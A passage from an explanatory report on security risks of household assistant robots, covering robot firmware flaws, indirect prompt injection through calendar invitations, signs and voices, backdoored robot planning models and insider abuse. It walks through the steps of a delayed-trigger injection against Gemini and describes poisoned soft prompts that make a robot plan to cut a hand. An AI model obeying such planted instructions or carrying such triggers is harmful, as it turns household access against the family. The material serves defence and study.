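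Laflamme went further than the UniPwn researchers by testing whether the attack could spread from one robot to the next, but only with two robots in one room. To keep spreading, the attack requires each infected robot to be within Bluetooth range of another vulnerable one. That might happen in a laboratory or warehouse with dozens of G1s, but hardly any streets have two of them in December 2026.

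Unitree responded much better this time. In July, before Laflamme published, it added the missing ownership check to its cloud, which stops a stranger from getting the key to somebody else's robot. Owners didn't have to install anything. Unitree also paid Laflamme a bounty, which Paganini puts at $5,000, and Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

The flaws on the robot itself took longer to address. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that, as of 27 August, an owner could still recover the key to their own robot, and nobody had verified a firmware version that fixed the other flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which is supposed to block the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. The update process may also need fixing,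 since NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warned in February that an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would accept them as genuine.

The researchers demonstrated root access to Unitree robots and access to stored keys, but none of them used a stolen credential to open a family's door or spend its money. Whether an attacker could do that through a robot with the example household's eight grants would depend on how its maker stored the tokens and which requests the services accepted.

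### Flaws and attacks

Other makers' robots have these problems too. All three consumer robots in which IOActive found the 38 flaws left critical functions open to anyone who could connect. Hypershell's exoskeleton accepted 177 Bluetooth commands without authentication from up to 70 metres away, including some that controlled its motors. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

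A broader count comes from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. On 2 December 2026, it launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives these results from its first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
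| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 records require an attacker to touch the hardware, so a locked front door is little protection against most of the known flaws. AI software has confirmed fixes for 90% of its flaws, a higher proportion than robots have, so robot makers do seem to be worse at fixing flaws or at documenting the fixes. But some of the 128 robot flaws without a confirmed fix may have been fixed anyway, as seems to be true of UniBLEed.

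These numbers depend heavily on how hard researchers look, and they don't measure how often anyone attacks a home. In 2017, IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in over a dozen robots, or about four per robot. The 2026 figure was almost 13 per robot, but robots may not have become three times less secure, because the later team used an AI agent for much of the search.

Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (2026) reports that the security firm Forescout used AI to examine ten pieces of networking software and confirmed 99 flaws in about 90 hours, including the time spent checking them. An earlier project on similar software took roughly nine months of manual analysis. However, the new system found only 33 of the 82 known flaws that Forescout used as a test.

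Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A more expensive humanoid may have no recorded flaws only because no outsider has bought one and taken it apart.

A flaw record also doesn't show whether the flaw is exploitable in a particular place or whether attackers already use it, as Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig explains in ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’*. UniPwn, for example, is critical only for households with a Unitree robot.

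Mediasat's *TVs, smart plugs and NAS drives account for two-thirds of smart home* (2026) reports that 10.4 million home routers logged 5.4 billion security events between January and September 2026. About 90% were port scans, which are automated checks for services that respond at an address, not break-ins. That is roughly two scans per router per day. The data come from Netgear and Bitdefender, which sell protection against such attacks. They also can't show how often people attack robots over Bluetooth, because that traffic doesn't pass through the router.

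Decoy devices can catch attacks that nobody has reported. According to ITPro's *Hackers are exploiting flaws faster than companies can disclose them*, Forescout found that an attacker had exploited a flaw in one of its decoys, a piece of networking equipment, two weeks before the firm published the details. Decoy home robots could provide similar evidence, but they could detect an attack like UniPwn only if the attacker were within radio range.

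Mayoral-Vilches cites a review that found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid as of 2025. That is weak evidence that humanoids are safe, because few are in homes and an owner might not notice an intruder. Hackers have already attacked simpler robots. In 2024 they exploited flaws in Ecovacs vacuums to spy on owners, shout slurs at them and harass their dogs, according to PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots*.

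## Attacks through what the robot reads, hears and sees

An attacker can also misuse the family's accounts without breaking into the robot. The robot reads emails, calendar entries and web pages that strangers can write, and its microphones and cameras pick up whatever is nearby. If it follows an instruction hidden in that material, it acts with its own valid credentials.

### The confused deputy

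This kind of failure is much older than language models. Norm Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a "nearly true" case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a protected system directory, which held Tymshare's billing records too, so the operators had given it permission to write there. One customer, who had no permission to write to the billing file, named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

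Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and no way to state which it was using. A *confused deputy* is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy rejected the obvious fix, checking for the billing file's name, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to send output there. His solution was a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Customers could then pass the compiler only files they already had permission to change.

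Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's blog post, applies Hardy's idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using other software. The idea fits an assistant robot well because the adults gave it authority over the front door, and it spends much of the day processing text from people who have no such authority.

### Why language models are easy to confuse

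A language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream. For the plumber's visit, the stream contains the maker's standing instructions, the adult's request, the calendar entries and the confirmation email. Markers separate these parts, and makers train their models to give the user's instructions priority over anything in an email. But a model learns that priority from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it. A well-designed database, by contrast, receives a command and a customer's name through separate channels and never runs the name as a command.

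An attacker can therefore do more to a language model than the customer did to Hardy's compiler. The customer could only choose a file name, and the compiler did its usual job with it. A hostile email can change which action the robot takes, which service it uses and what it tells the family afterwards.

The robot can't ignore everything in emails, because its job depends on them. If the plumber's firm writes that he will use the side entrance, the robot should go there. Even a model that never followed a hidden instruction would be open to lies. A forged email that moves the appointment from three o'clock to two contains only false information, but it might lead the robot to open the door an hour early. Preventing that requires checking who sent the email.

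### An injection in the example household

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads while working for its user, and the system follows them. Suppose a burglar knows the email address of one of the adults and sends a calendar invitation for a parcel delivery at eleven on Thursday. The invitation also contains an instruction for the robot to disarm the alarm and unlock the front door at that time. On Wednesday evening, the adult asks the robot what is happening tomorrow, and it reads the invitation.

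If the model follows the instruction, the robot can carry it out with the two grants it already has. The adult hears an ordinary summary of Thursday's appointments. The next day, the lock's record shows that the robot opened the door, as it did for the plumber. An app that asks for approval would let the adult stop this, but a request to let in a delivery looks reasonable, and the adult might well tap "yes".

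The same method works with other material and other grants:

| What the attacker controls | When the robot reads it | Grant the robot uses | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | An adult asks about tomorrow | Alarm and door lock | An unfamiliar entry and a normal unlocking record |
| Email | The robot looks for the plumber's confirmation | Email, to forward a bank letter | The right appointment time, and an extra message in the sent folder |
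| Product review | The robot reorders rice | Shopping account, to add a gift card | One more item on the order confirmation |
| Card left on the hall table | The robot tidies the hall | Heating, to turn it off | A cold room, with no obvious cause |

In the first, third and fourth rows, the robot reads the attacker's text in one place and acts through a different service. The attacker has no access to the lock and needs only a way to put text in front of a robot that does, so blocking the attacker's own access would not prevent the attack.

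### The Gemini calendar study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated such an attack on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which could read a user's calendar and email and control household devices through Google Home. They tested it only on their own accounts. An attacker needed a laptop and the victim's email address, but no access to the model's inner workings. The victim's calendar settings determined whether the attacker's invitation appeared automatically, and could favour senders the victim already knew, such as a colleague or a former friend.

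Gemini already had a safeguard against this. One language model planned the work and started specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. The agents could not start each other, so the calendar agent had no direct way to turn on the boiler. The researchers got round this with a delayed trigger:

1. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events.
2. The calendar agent returned the event titles to the planning model. One title contained an instruction to wait until the victim said something like "thank you" and then use a home device.
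3. Gemini listed the events as usual.
4. The victim thanked Gemini, and the planning model started the home agent, as its design allowed.

The researchers used this method to turn on lights and a boiler and open the windows of an apartment. With similar invitations, they deleted a calendar event, started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The attacks that opened other apps worked only through Android phones. Nassi and colleagues mention that a burglar might want to unlock doors, but they don't report testing this.

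The paper counts 14 scenarios but demonstrates slightly fewer. For disinformation, it relies on another researcher's earlier work. It describes a worm that would steal a victim's contacts and email itself to them, but only as an extension of the email theft attack.

They rated each scenario by its impact and its likelihood. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Most scenarios scored 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the target, 3 for preparation time and 2 for the user's involvement:

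(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 upwards was "very likely". The researchers rated four scenarios as critical (opening the windows, streaming video, stealing emails and the worm), two as very high and four as high, including the lights and the boiler. In total, 10 of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, were rated high or above, though the paper gives 73%. These ratings are the researchers' judgements about difficulty and harm, not measurements of how often the attacks worked or how often criminals use them.

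The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded by requiring confirmation more often before sensitive actions, tightening its handling of links, and using classifiers to look for hostile instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defences worked. Its statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. The study is good evidence that a widely used assistant had this weakness in early 2025, but not that the same invitations would work in December 2026.

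Nassi and colleagues estimated that good defences would lower the likelihood of the attacks to "unlikely", assuming that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of powerful processors and months of preparation. The new score is 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17, and "moderately likely" starts at 1.2. One extra point for any of the six factors would move the attacks into that category, and AI systems that write the attacks may already have made expertise less necessary.

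Persistence is another problem for a robot that works in the same house for years. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides the Zoom attack into stages, points out that the hostile invitation can take effect whenever the user asks about the calendar, though this isn't guaranteed. Restarting the robot would not remove the invitation. Nassi and colleagues also expect attacks on assistants that process incoming messages automatically, with no question needed from the user. A robot that checks the mailbox for deliveries every morning would be a suitable target.

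### Signs and voices

An attacker can also supply text through the robot's cameras. A vision-language model can read writing in a picture, so a sheet of paper taped to the front door can carry an instruction just as an email can. The robot should obey some written notes, such as a warning about a wet floor or the parent's request for tea, but a piece of paper usually has nothing to establish who wrote it, whereas an email at least has a sender's address that software can check.

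The closest measurements come from AI agents that operate a computer using pictures of its screen. VentureBeat reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model released in February 2026. All 200 injection attempts failed in a coding environment, but when the model operated a screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists success rates of 0.56% of attempts for coding and 0.54% for operating a screen. The older model's large gap between coding and screen use doesn't seem, then, to be an unavoidable result of reading from pictures. Attacks on a robot may be less reliable because a notice in a dim hallway is harder to read than a screen.

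An attacker might also edit warning signs out of the camera pictures that a robot sends to the cloud, so that the robot enters a dangerous area. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a possible attack but didn't test it. It requires access to the connection or the servers, whereas a false notice requires only paper and tape.

A spoken command is even simpler. A visitor, someone shouting through the letterbox, a television or a caller on speakerphone could all try one. A robot that matches voices should reject most of these commands, although a recording or a good imitation of an adult might succeed. Voice matching gives no protection when the robot is asked to process speech. If an adult asks for a summary of a voicemail, the caller's words enter the model's input just as an email would. Nassi and colleagues cite experiments that encoded prompts in images and audio, so a person in the room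 might not recognise the instruction.

People with permission to talk to the robot can also try to persuade its model to ignore its restrictions, which is called a *jailbreak*. The user is the attacker in this case, rather than the victim as in an indirect injection. In 2024, Alexander Robey and colleagues published RoboPAIR, a method that automates jailbreaks of robots controlled by language models.

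### Hidden triggers in robot models

Anyone who can influence a robot's training may be able to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular word or phrase, the *trigger*. In October 2026, Koetsier's *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* described a robot that attacked a mock hand with a knife after hearing one word. The research came from Binghamton University for the 2026 IROS robotics conference, and the underlying paper is *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025).

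The researchers attacked a common setup in which a robot sends requests to a large language model on a server. To adapt the model to household tasks without changing the model itself, a developer trains a *soft prompt*, a small set of numbers sent with each request. The researchers added a trigger word and a harmful plan to about a tenth of the training examples. With the resulting soft prompt, the model produced normal plans for normal requests and the harmful plan whenever the trigger word appeared.

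The researchers used an optimisation method to choose the triggers, which were mostly meaningless words. This made the backdoor harder to discover by accident. When they picked ten triggers by simpler methods, unrelated words also produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With ten optimised triggers, the figure was 2.5%.

An attack counted as fully successful if the plan included every harmful step, such as finding a knife, picking it up and cutting a hand. Across seven language models with two triggers each, the success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. Without a trigger, the models gave the correct, harmless response at least 99.4% of the time. In a simulated home, their average success at six ordinary tasks was slightly higher after the attack than before it. A family or tester who never used the trigger would therefore probably notice nothing wrong.

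The physical demonstration used a robot arm on a wheeled base, a toy knife and a toy hand. The researchers included the trigger in a request to serve an apple, and the robot carried out the harmful plan. Al Nahian and colleagues give no success rate for the physical robot. Koetsier calls the robot a humanoid and reports nearly 100% success "across various robot models", but that figure refers to plans from seven language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

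The attacker also needs a lot of access. The paper assumes an attacker who supplies the training data or can interfere with the training of the soft prompt, but can't alter the robot's hardware or the central language model. Someone must then get the trigger into a request. A dishonest supplier of household training data could tamper with the training, and a visitor could then say the trigger, a word that means nothing to anyone else in the room.

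The trigger can be an ordinary phrase. In *TrapVLA* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and instructions directly into movements. They used a language model to write possible opening phrases for a request and kept those that another model scored as most predictable, which gave them a trigger that could plausibly begin any instruction. The backdoor made the robot's gripper miss its target in a way the attacker had chosen, and an owner could easily mistake the miss for clumsiness.

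Sinha and colleagues add that the attacker might never deal with the robot's maker. Many robot models build on a general language model trained on text from the internet, and poisoned text could create a backdoor that passes into the robot. The maker often can't inspect that training data. This route is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

### How often injections succeed in 2026

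Success rates in prompt injection tests vary widely because the tests allow different numbers of attempts and define success differently. The figures below come from software agents. A robot using the same model might be more or less vulnerable, depending on the rest of its design.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition, run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 participants tried to attack AI agents based on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker might not need to know which model a robot uses.

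Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a later set of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from the same competition. An attack succeeds if it gets the agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

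Anthropic ran this comparison itself. It tested its own models without their usual extra safeguards and its competitors' models in their publicly available form, using attacks that had already worked on several models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition up to August 2026, and two models' scores aren't directly comparable if they come from different rounds.

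The newest results are less reassuring. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI agents as the attackers. Sixteen agents, working in eight pairs, shared notes and tried up to 320 injections per scenario. They received a score after each attempt, which they could use to improve the next one. The 100 scenarios were built from tools that included email, shopping, thermostats, security cameras and medication reminders.

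An attack succeeded if the target model immediately made one particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. The tool's name and all numbers had to match exactly, and any text had to match almost exactly. In one example, a user books a tutoring session and the injection makes the assistant record a set of vital signs in a health tracker. The researchers chose goals that weren't obviously harmful, because a model might refuse a harmful action even after an injection had fooled it. This tests whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions, which is the more relevant question for a robot, since actions such as unlocking a door are also usually harmless.

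| Test | Model under attack | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmful actions | Claude Opus 5 | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Anthropic, harmful actions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 / 15 | 3.1% / 20.0% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, unrelated tool calls | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, unrelated tool calls | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 / 320 | 66% / 90% |
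| Kurakin and colleagues, unrelated tool calls | Kimi K3 | 150 / 320 | 95% / 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack for 150 attempts when the attacking agents used any of three weaker Gemini models, but it failed in 13 scenarios when they used Argon too. A robot that resists today's attacks may therefore become vulnerable when attackers get better models, even if nobody changes the robot.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences Google runs outside the model, so a finished product should do better. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacking model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's extra safeguards on. The system card lists at least one success in 11 scenarios when those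 safeguards were off and extended reasoning was on. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the DeepMind results support that view.

Makers may choose smaller models for robots because they are cheaper and faster. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers many such models, found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised on average, as judged by a language model, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. The rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and only 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Haiku's success at the user's own task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. A robot could likewise refuse to send the parent's medical letters to a stranger and still fail to order the groceries.

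### Why a low rate per attempt still matters

An attacker can send more than one message. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each hostile message had a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds would be about 18%. The 100 messages exclude ordinary email, so a family that nobody targets faces a much smaller risk.

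Real attempts aren't independent, since the result of one helps predict the result of the next. The table compares measured results with those expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan test with especially strong attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
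|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Some situations are much easier to attack than others, so an average success rate can understate the risk in the weakest ones. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 using extended reasoning to operate a screen, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker had roughly a 7.5% chance per attempt. A robot could similarly be safe when reading emails but vulnerable when reading shopping pages.

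Attackers can also learn from failure, which makes later attempts more dangerous. In the DeepMind test, Argon's attack on itself had succeeded in 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 34% after 320. At a constant rate, it would have succeeded in about 26% after 320. With only 100 scenarios, some of the difference may be chance, but it is consistent with agents that share notes and improve their attacks.

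Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the target, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This applies more to a company's private software than to a household robot. An attacker could buy the same model of robot as the family's, as tokay0 bought a Shark vacuum, practise on it and send the family only the message that worked. That message might still fail because the family's emails and settings would differ from those on the attacker's robot.

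Attack results are also not independent across a fleet. Robots of one model run much the same software, so a message that works on one will probably work on many others. Suppose an attacker sends a message to 10,000 robots, with an average 1% chance of compromising each one. The expected number of compromised robots is 100 whether or not the results are independent. If they are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be close to 100, whereas if they are strongly linked, most messages will compromise almost no robots and an occasional one will compromise thousands.

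## Insiders: household members, company staff and the AI model itself

Insiders already have legitimate access, so they can skip most of an outsider's work. A burglar who uses a hostile calendar invitation to get the robot to open a family's door has to find an email address, write a message that fools the robot and hope that nobody notices the strange appointment. An adult in the household could open the door from the robot's app in a few seconds.

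An insider already has a valid credential, so they don't need to steal one or break in. They also know the household's routines. A carer, for example, knows without checking the heating schedule that the adults leave at eight and that the parent sleeps after lunch. An outsider often has to act before somebody fixes the flaw they are using, whereas a family member can look through the cameras for a few minutes a day for years. The adult who set up the robot can usually change its settings too, for example by turning off a notification or removing another person's permission to give orders.

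Insiders are also hard to detect because their actions look normal. A camera company might notice a login from another country, but when a husband checks the hall camera at eleven at night, the log entry is the same whether he is expecting a parcel or finding out when his wife came home.

Insiders risk being caught because their victims often know who they are, and a log that ties each action to a named person can be used as evidence. That risk deters an employee who could lose a job more than it deters someone who already controls the household.

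### The person who administers the robot

Research on smart homes usually separates the primary user, who sets up and manages the devices, from everyone else in the home. Geeng and Roesner studied 18 people in homes with several users. According to *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy in a Home Networking Environment* (2022), they found that the technology reproduced the household's existing power relations, such as those between parent and child, and gave the person in charge of it more functions than the others. The study can show how this happens, but its sample is too small to establish how common it is.

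The other residents may not have the app. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) cites research in which primary users restricted other residents so they couldn't change settings, landlords read smart-speaker transcripts or watched security footage remotely, and parents used smart-lock records to see when their children came home. Many of these people probably thought they were being careful. The adults in the example household installed cameras because the parent might fall, but they can also use them to see what she eats and who visits her.

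An abuser can use that control against a partner. Alshehri and Ben Salem (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, reviewed research on intimate partner violence (IPV) in smart homes and concluded that the devices make abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser. The abuser rarely needs technical skill. For *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed and colleagues (2018) interviewed 89 people, including survivors and professionals who help them, and found that many abusers used the ordinary screens of a device or account. They described this attacker as fully authenticated and "UI-bound", meaning limited to the user interface.

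Nellie Bowles described abuse through smart home devices in *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (New York Times, 2018), based on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner switched itself off. Another woman's front door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. The accounts come from people who sought help or worked with those who did, so they don't show how common such abuse is in smart homes.

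The example household's grants would allow much the same behaviour:

| Grant | What the administrator could learn | What the administrator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Door lock | When the other adult leaves and returns | Lock the door against them |
| Indoor cameras | Who visits and what they do | Mention private moments later, so that the other adult feels watched |
| Calendar | An appointment with a lawyer | Delete it or move it |
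| Heating | Whether somebody has turned the heating up | Make the house cold from the office |
| Medicine dispenser | Whether the parent took a dose | Stop the robot from releasing it |

Unlike a fixed camera, a robot can follow someone into another room. A NEO's owner can pilot it remotely, so an abusive partner could use it from work to look around the bedroom and open the drawers. This is an extrapolation from abuse involving locks, cameras and thermostats.

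Finer permissions are the usual proposal for homes with several users. Many smart-home systems give a person either complete access or none, but people want something in between. *KRATOS* (2019), which proposes a system with finer permissions, cites a survey of 425 smart-home users whose access-control needs depended on preferences, social norms and relationships. Such a system could let the parent turn up her own heating without giving her access to the cameras.

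Account limits don't restrain the person who sets them. An abusive administrator can give a partner a limited account and keep full control. To protect the partner, the robot would need some functions that the administrator can't turn off, such as a visible sign that someone is watching through its cameras and a way for anyone in the room to stop it. A log of every command, open to everyone in the household, would also help, but the abuser could use it to see exactly when the partner came home.

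It is unclear how much of this research applies to violent homes. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) notes that most studies of these power imbalances describe primary users who negotiate and secondary users who passively accept the result. A design that works for a couple who disagree about the thermostat might fail badly for someone who is afraid of the other person in the house.

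### Carers, guests and people who have left

The carer has less control over the robot than the adults do, but plenty of opportunity to misuse it. She is alone with it and the parent for hours, and it recognises her voice. If it follows her instructions, she could ask it when the adults will be back. She is also vulnerable, because the adults can watch her work through the robot's cameras, and she may not have agreed to this or even know that it records. Guests face the same risk while they visit.

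People often keep their access after the relationship that justified it has ended. Suppose a carer leaves in March and nobody removes her from the app. In June she could still see whether the house is empty. Everything still works when a family forgets to remove someone, so they get no reminder to do it. An end date would stop her access even if the family forgot.

Separation is harder because the person who leaves may be the administrator. If one of the adults moves out and keeps the account, the other lives with a robot that someone outside the house controls. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem in ordinary families. In the study, other residents struggled to control a smart home while the primary user was away, even though the system was built for several users.

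The remaining adult would need a way to take over the robot without the former partner's password, but any such procedure could also let an abuser take the robot from a victim. A maker could ask for proof of residence, which an abuser who still lives there can provide, or proof of purchase, which favours whoever paid. The robot should not announce the change until the person making it is ready, because an abuser who suddenly loses access may react violently.

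### Remote operators

When a household uses NEO's remote help, a 1X employee they have never met steers the robot through a chore that it can't yet do alone. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that the employee sees through the robot's cameras and hears through its microphones. The sessions also produce training data, which is meant to reduce the need for remote help.

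It is uncertain how often families will need this help. BGR suggests that tasks longer than about 30 seconds are probably too much for the robot alone. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* says that 1X has not specified which functions will work without a human at launch.

1X has announced several safeguards:

- **Consent.** The owner schedules each session and then admits the operator by voice or phone, as SMARTmania describes. The owner can end it at any time.
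- **A light.** Rings in place of the robot's ears change colour while an operator is connected. BGR says they turn blue.
- **Blurring.** The operator should see people only as blurred figures.
- **Forbidden rooms.** The owner can mark places, such as a bedroom or bathroom, that the robot may not enter.

These safeguards are much better than unrestricted access, and the consent rule is the most valuable because it limits when anyone can look. The others leave gaps. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces doesn't hide letters on the table. It also interprets the room ban as applying at all times, which would prevent the robot from cleaning a bathroom the family had put off limits. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, 1X plans to apply the ban only when a person is controlling the robot remotely. That would be more convenient, but the robot's cameras would still enter the bathroom.

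The light helps people who never agreed to the session only if they know what its colour means, and a guest probably won't. It would be more trustworthy if the hardware turned it on whenever someone else was viewing the cameras, because a light that depends on ordinary software can fail if that software is faulty or someone at the company changes it. A light that came on only for 1X's staff would also fail to warn the owner's partner when the owner was watching them through the cameras.

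One person consents for everybody, which raises the same problem as the administrator's control. In the example household, an adult could book a session for Tuesday afternoon, when only the parent and the carer are at home. Neither has the app, and the announced safeguards don't require the robot to ask for their consent.

Supporters of remote operation point out, BGR reports, that people already give up privacy when they let in a cleaner or a plumber. A remote operator is in some ways safer, because they can't pocket anything. But a family can see what a cleaner is looking at, and a cleaner doesn't normally leave with a recording of the visit. The operator's pictures may be passed on to other employees. SMARTmania reports that owners can forbid 1X to use their data to improve the robot, which should reduce this sharing, but the operator still sees the room.

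1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has acknowledged that a security breach is always possible, according to The Jerusalem Post. The company's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit its total liability to the $200 deposit, as far as the law allows, and don't mention remote sessions. Customers accept separate terms of sale when they buy the robot, and those may differ.

### What staff did with pictures from homes

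#### iRobot's contractors

The best-known leak from a home robot began in 2020, when development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum took pictures in the homes of testers and employees as part of routine data collection. iRobot sent pictures to Scale AI, a supplier of labelled training data, which had gig workers in Venezuela label the objects in them. Some of the workers shared at least 15 images in social media groups about their work. One showed a woman on the toilet, and others showed a child.

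The vacuum took the toilet picture as part of its normal work, and the abuse happened later, two companies away. Sinha and colleagues misread the case when they cite it as an example of how someone can steer a robot into recording people.

MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examined a general consent agreement that several testers had signed between 2019 and 2022. The agreement allowed iRobot to use images for machine learning but did not mention that other people would look at them. iRobot replied that separate terms covered tests whose images were meant for labelling, but it declined to share its agreements. Nearly a dozen participants complained to the magazine. One, who worked in IT for a bank, had understood that people would tag his videos and thought iRobot had disclosed the collection responsibly, but he objected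 that a contractor was able to export them.

Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy advocate, told MIT Technology Review that the forms made one person consent for everyone in the home. The agreement also encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from the spaces where the robot worked. Parents would probably struggle to do that several times a week, since the robot drives around the house.

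iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI after the magazine asked about the pictures. The company stressed that they came from testers, and there is no evidence that pictures from ordinary customers leaked in the same way. iRobot also had a good reputation. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation commissioned an outside security test of another model, the Roomba i3, which found "no issues of any kind". A test like that looks for ways to break into a vacuum, so it would not have caught a contractor sharing pictures that the company had sent him.

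#### Ring

Ring, a maker of doorbells and indoor cameras now owned by Amazon, gave its own staff far more access than iRobot's contractors had. The details come from the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law in the United States. The Record reports that Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them at trial.

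The FTC says that before September 2017, every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. Until July of that year, they could also download and share the videos freely. Between June and August 2017, one employee looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day.

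A colleague noticed and reported him. Her supervisor at first said it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took the report seriously only after seeing that the man watched just "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed some of his activity and dismissed him.

Ring narrowed staff access in stages, and the complaint describes further misuse during that time. In January 2018, an employee used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her stored videos. In May 2018, another employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings, which let him get around her own settings. Ring did not require a customer's consent before most staff could watch a private video until February 2019.

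The FTC says that Ring discovered these incidents because people reported them. Ring's records of who watched what were too poor to show how many other incidents there were. The figure of 81 women is therefore a minimum for one employee and is little help in estimating the total.

Better monitoring might have caught more, but it is difficult when looking at customers' videos is part of the job. Suppose a robot maker's staff properly open 10,000 recordings a day, and one dishonest employee opens another 10. A detector flags 90% of the improper viewings and only 1% of the proper ones:

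- improper viewings flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- proper viewings flagged: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

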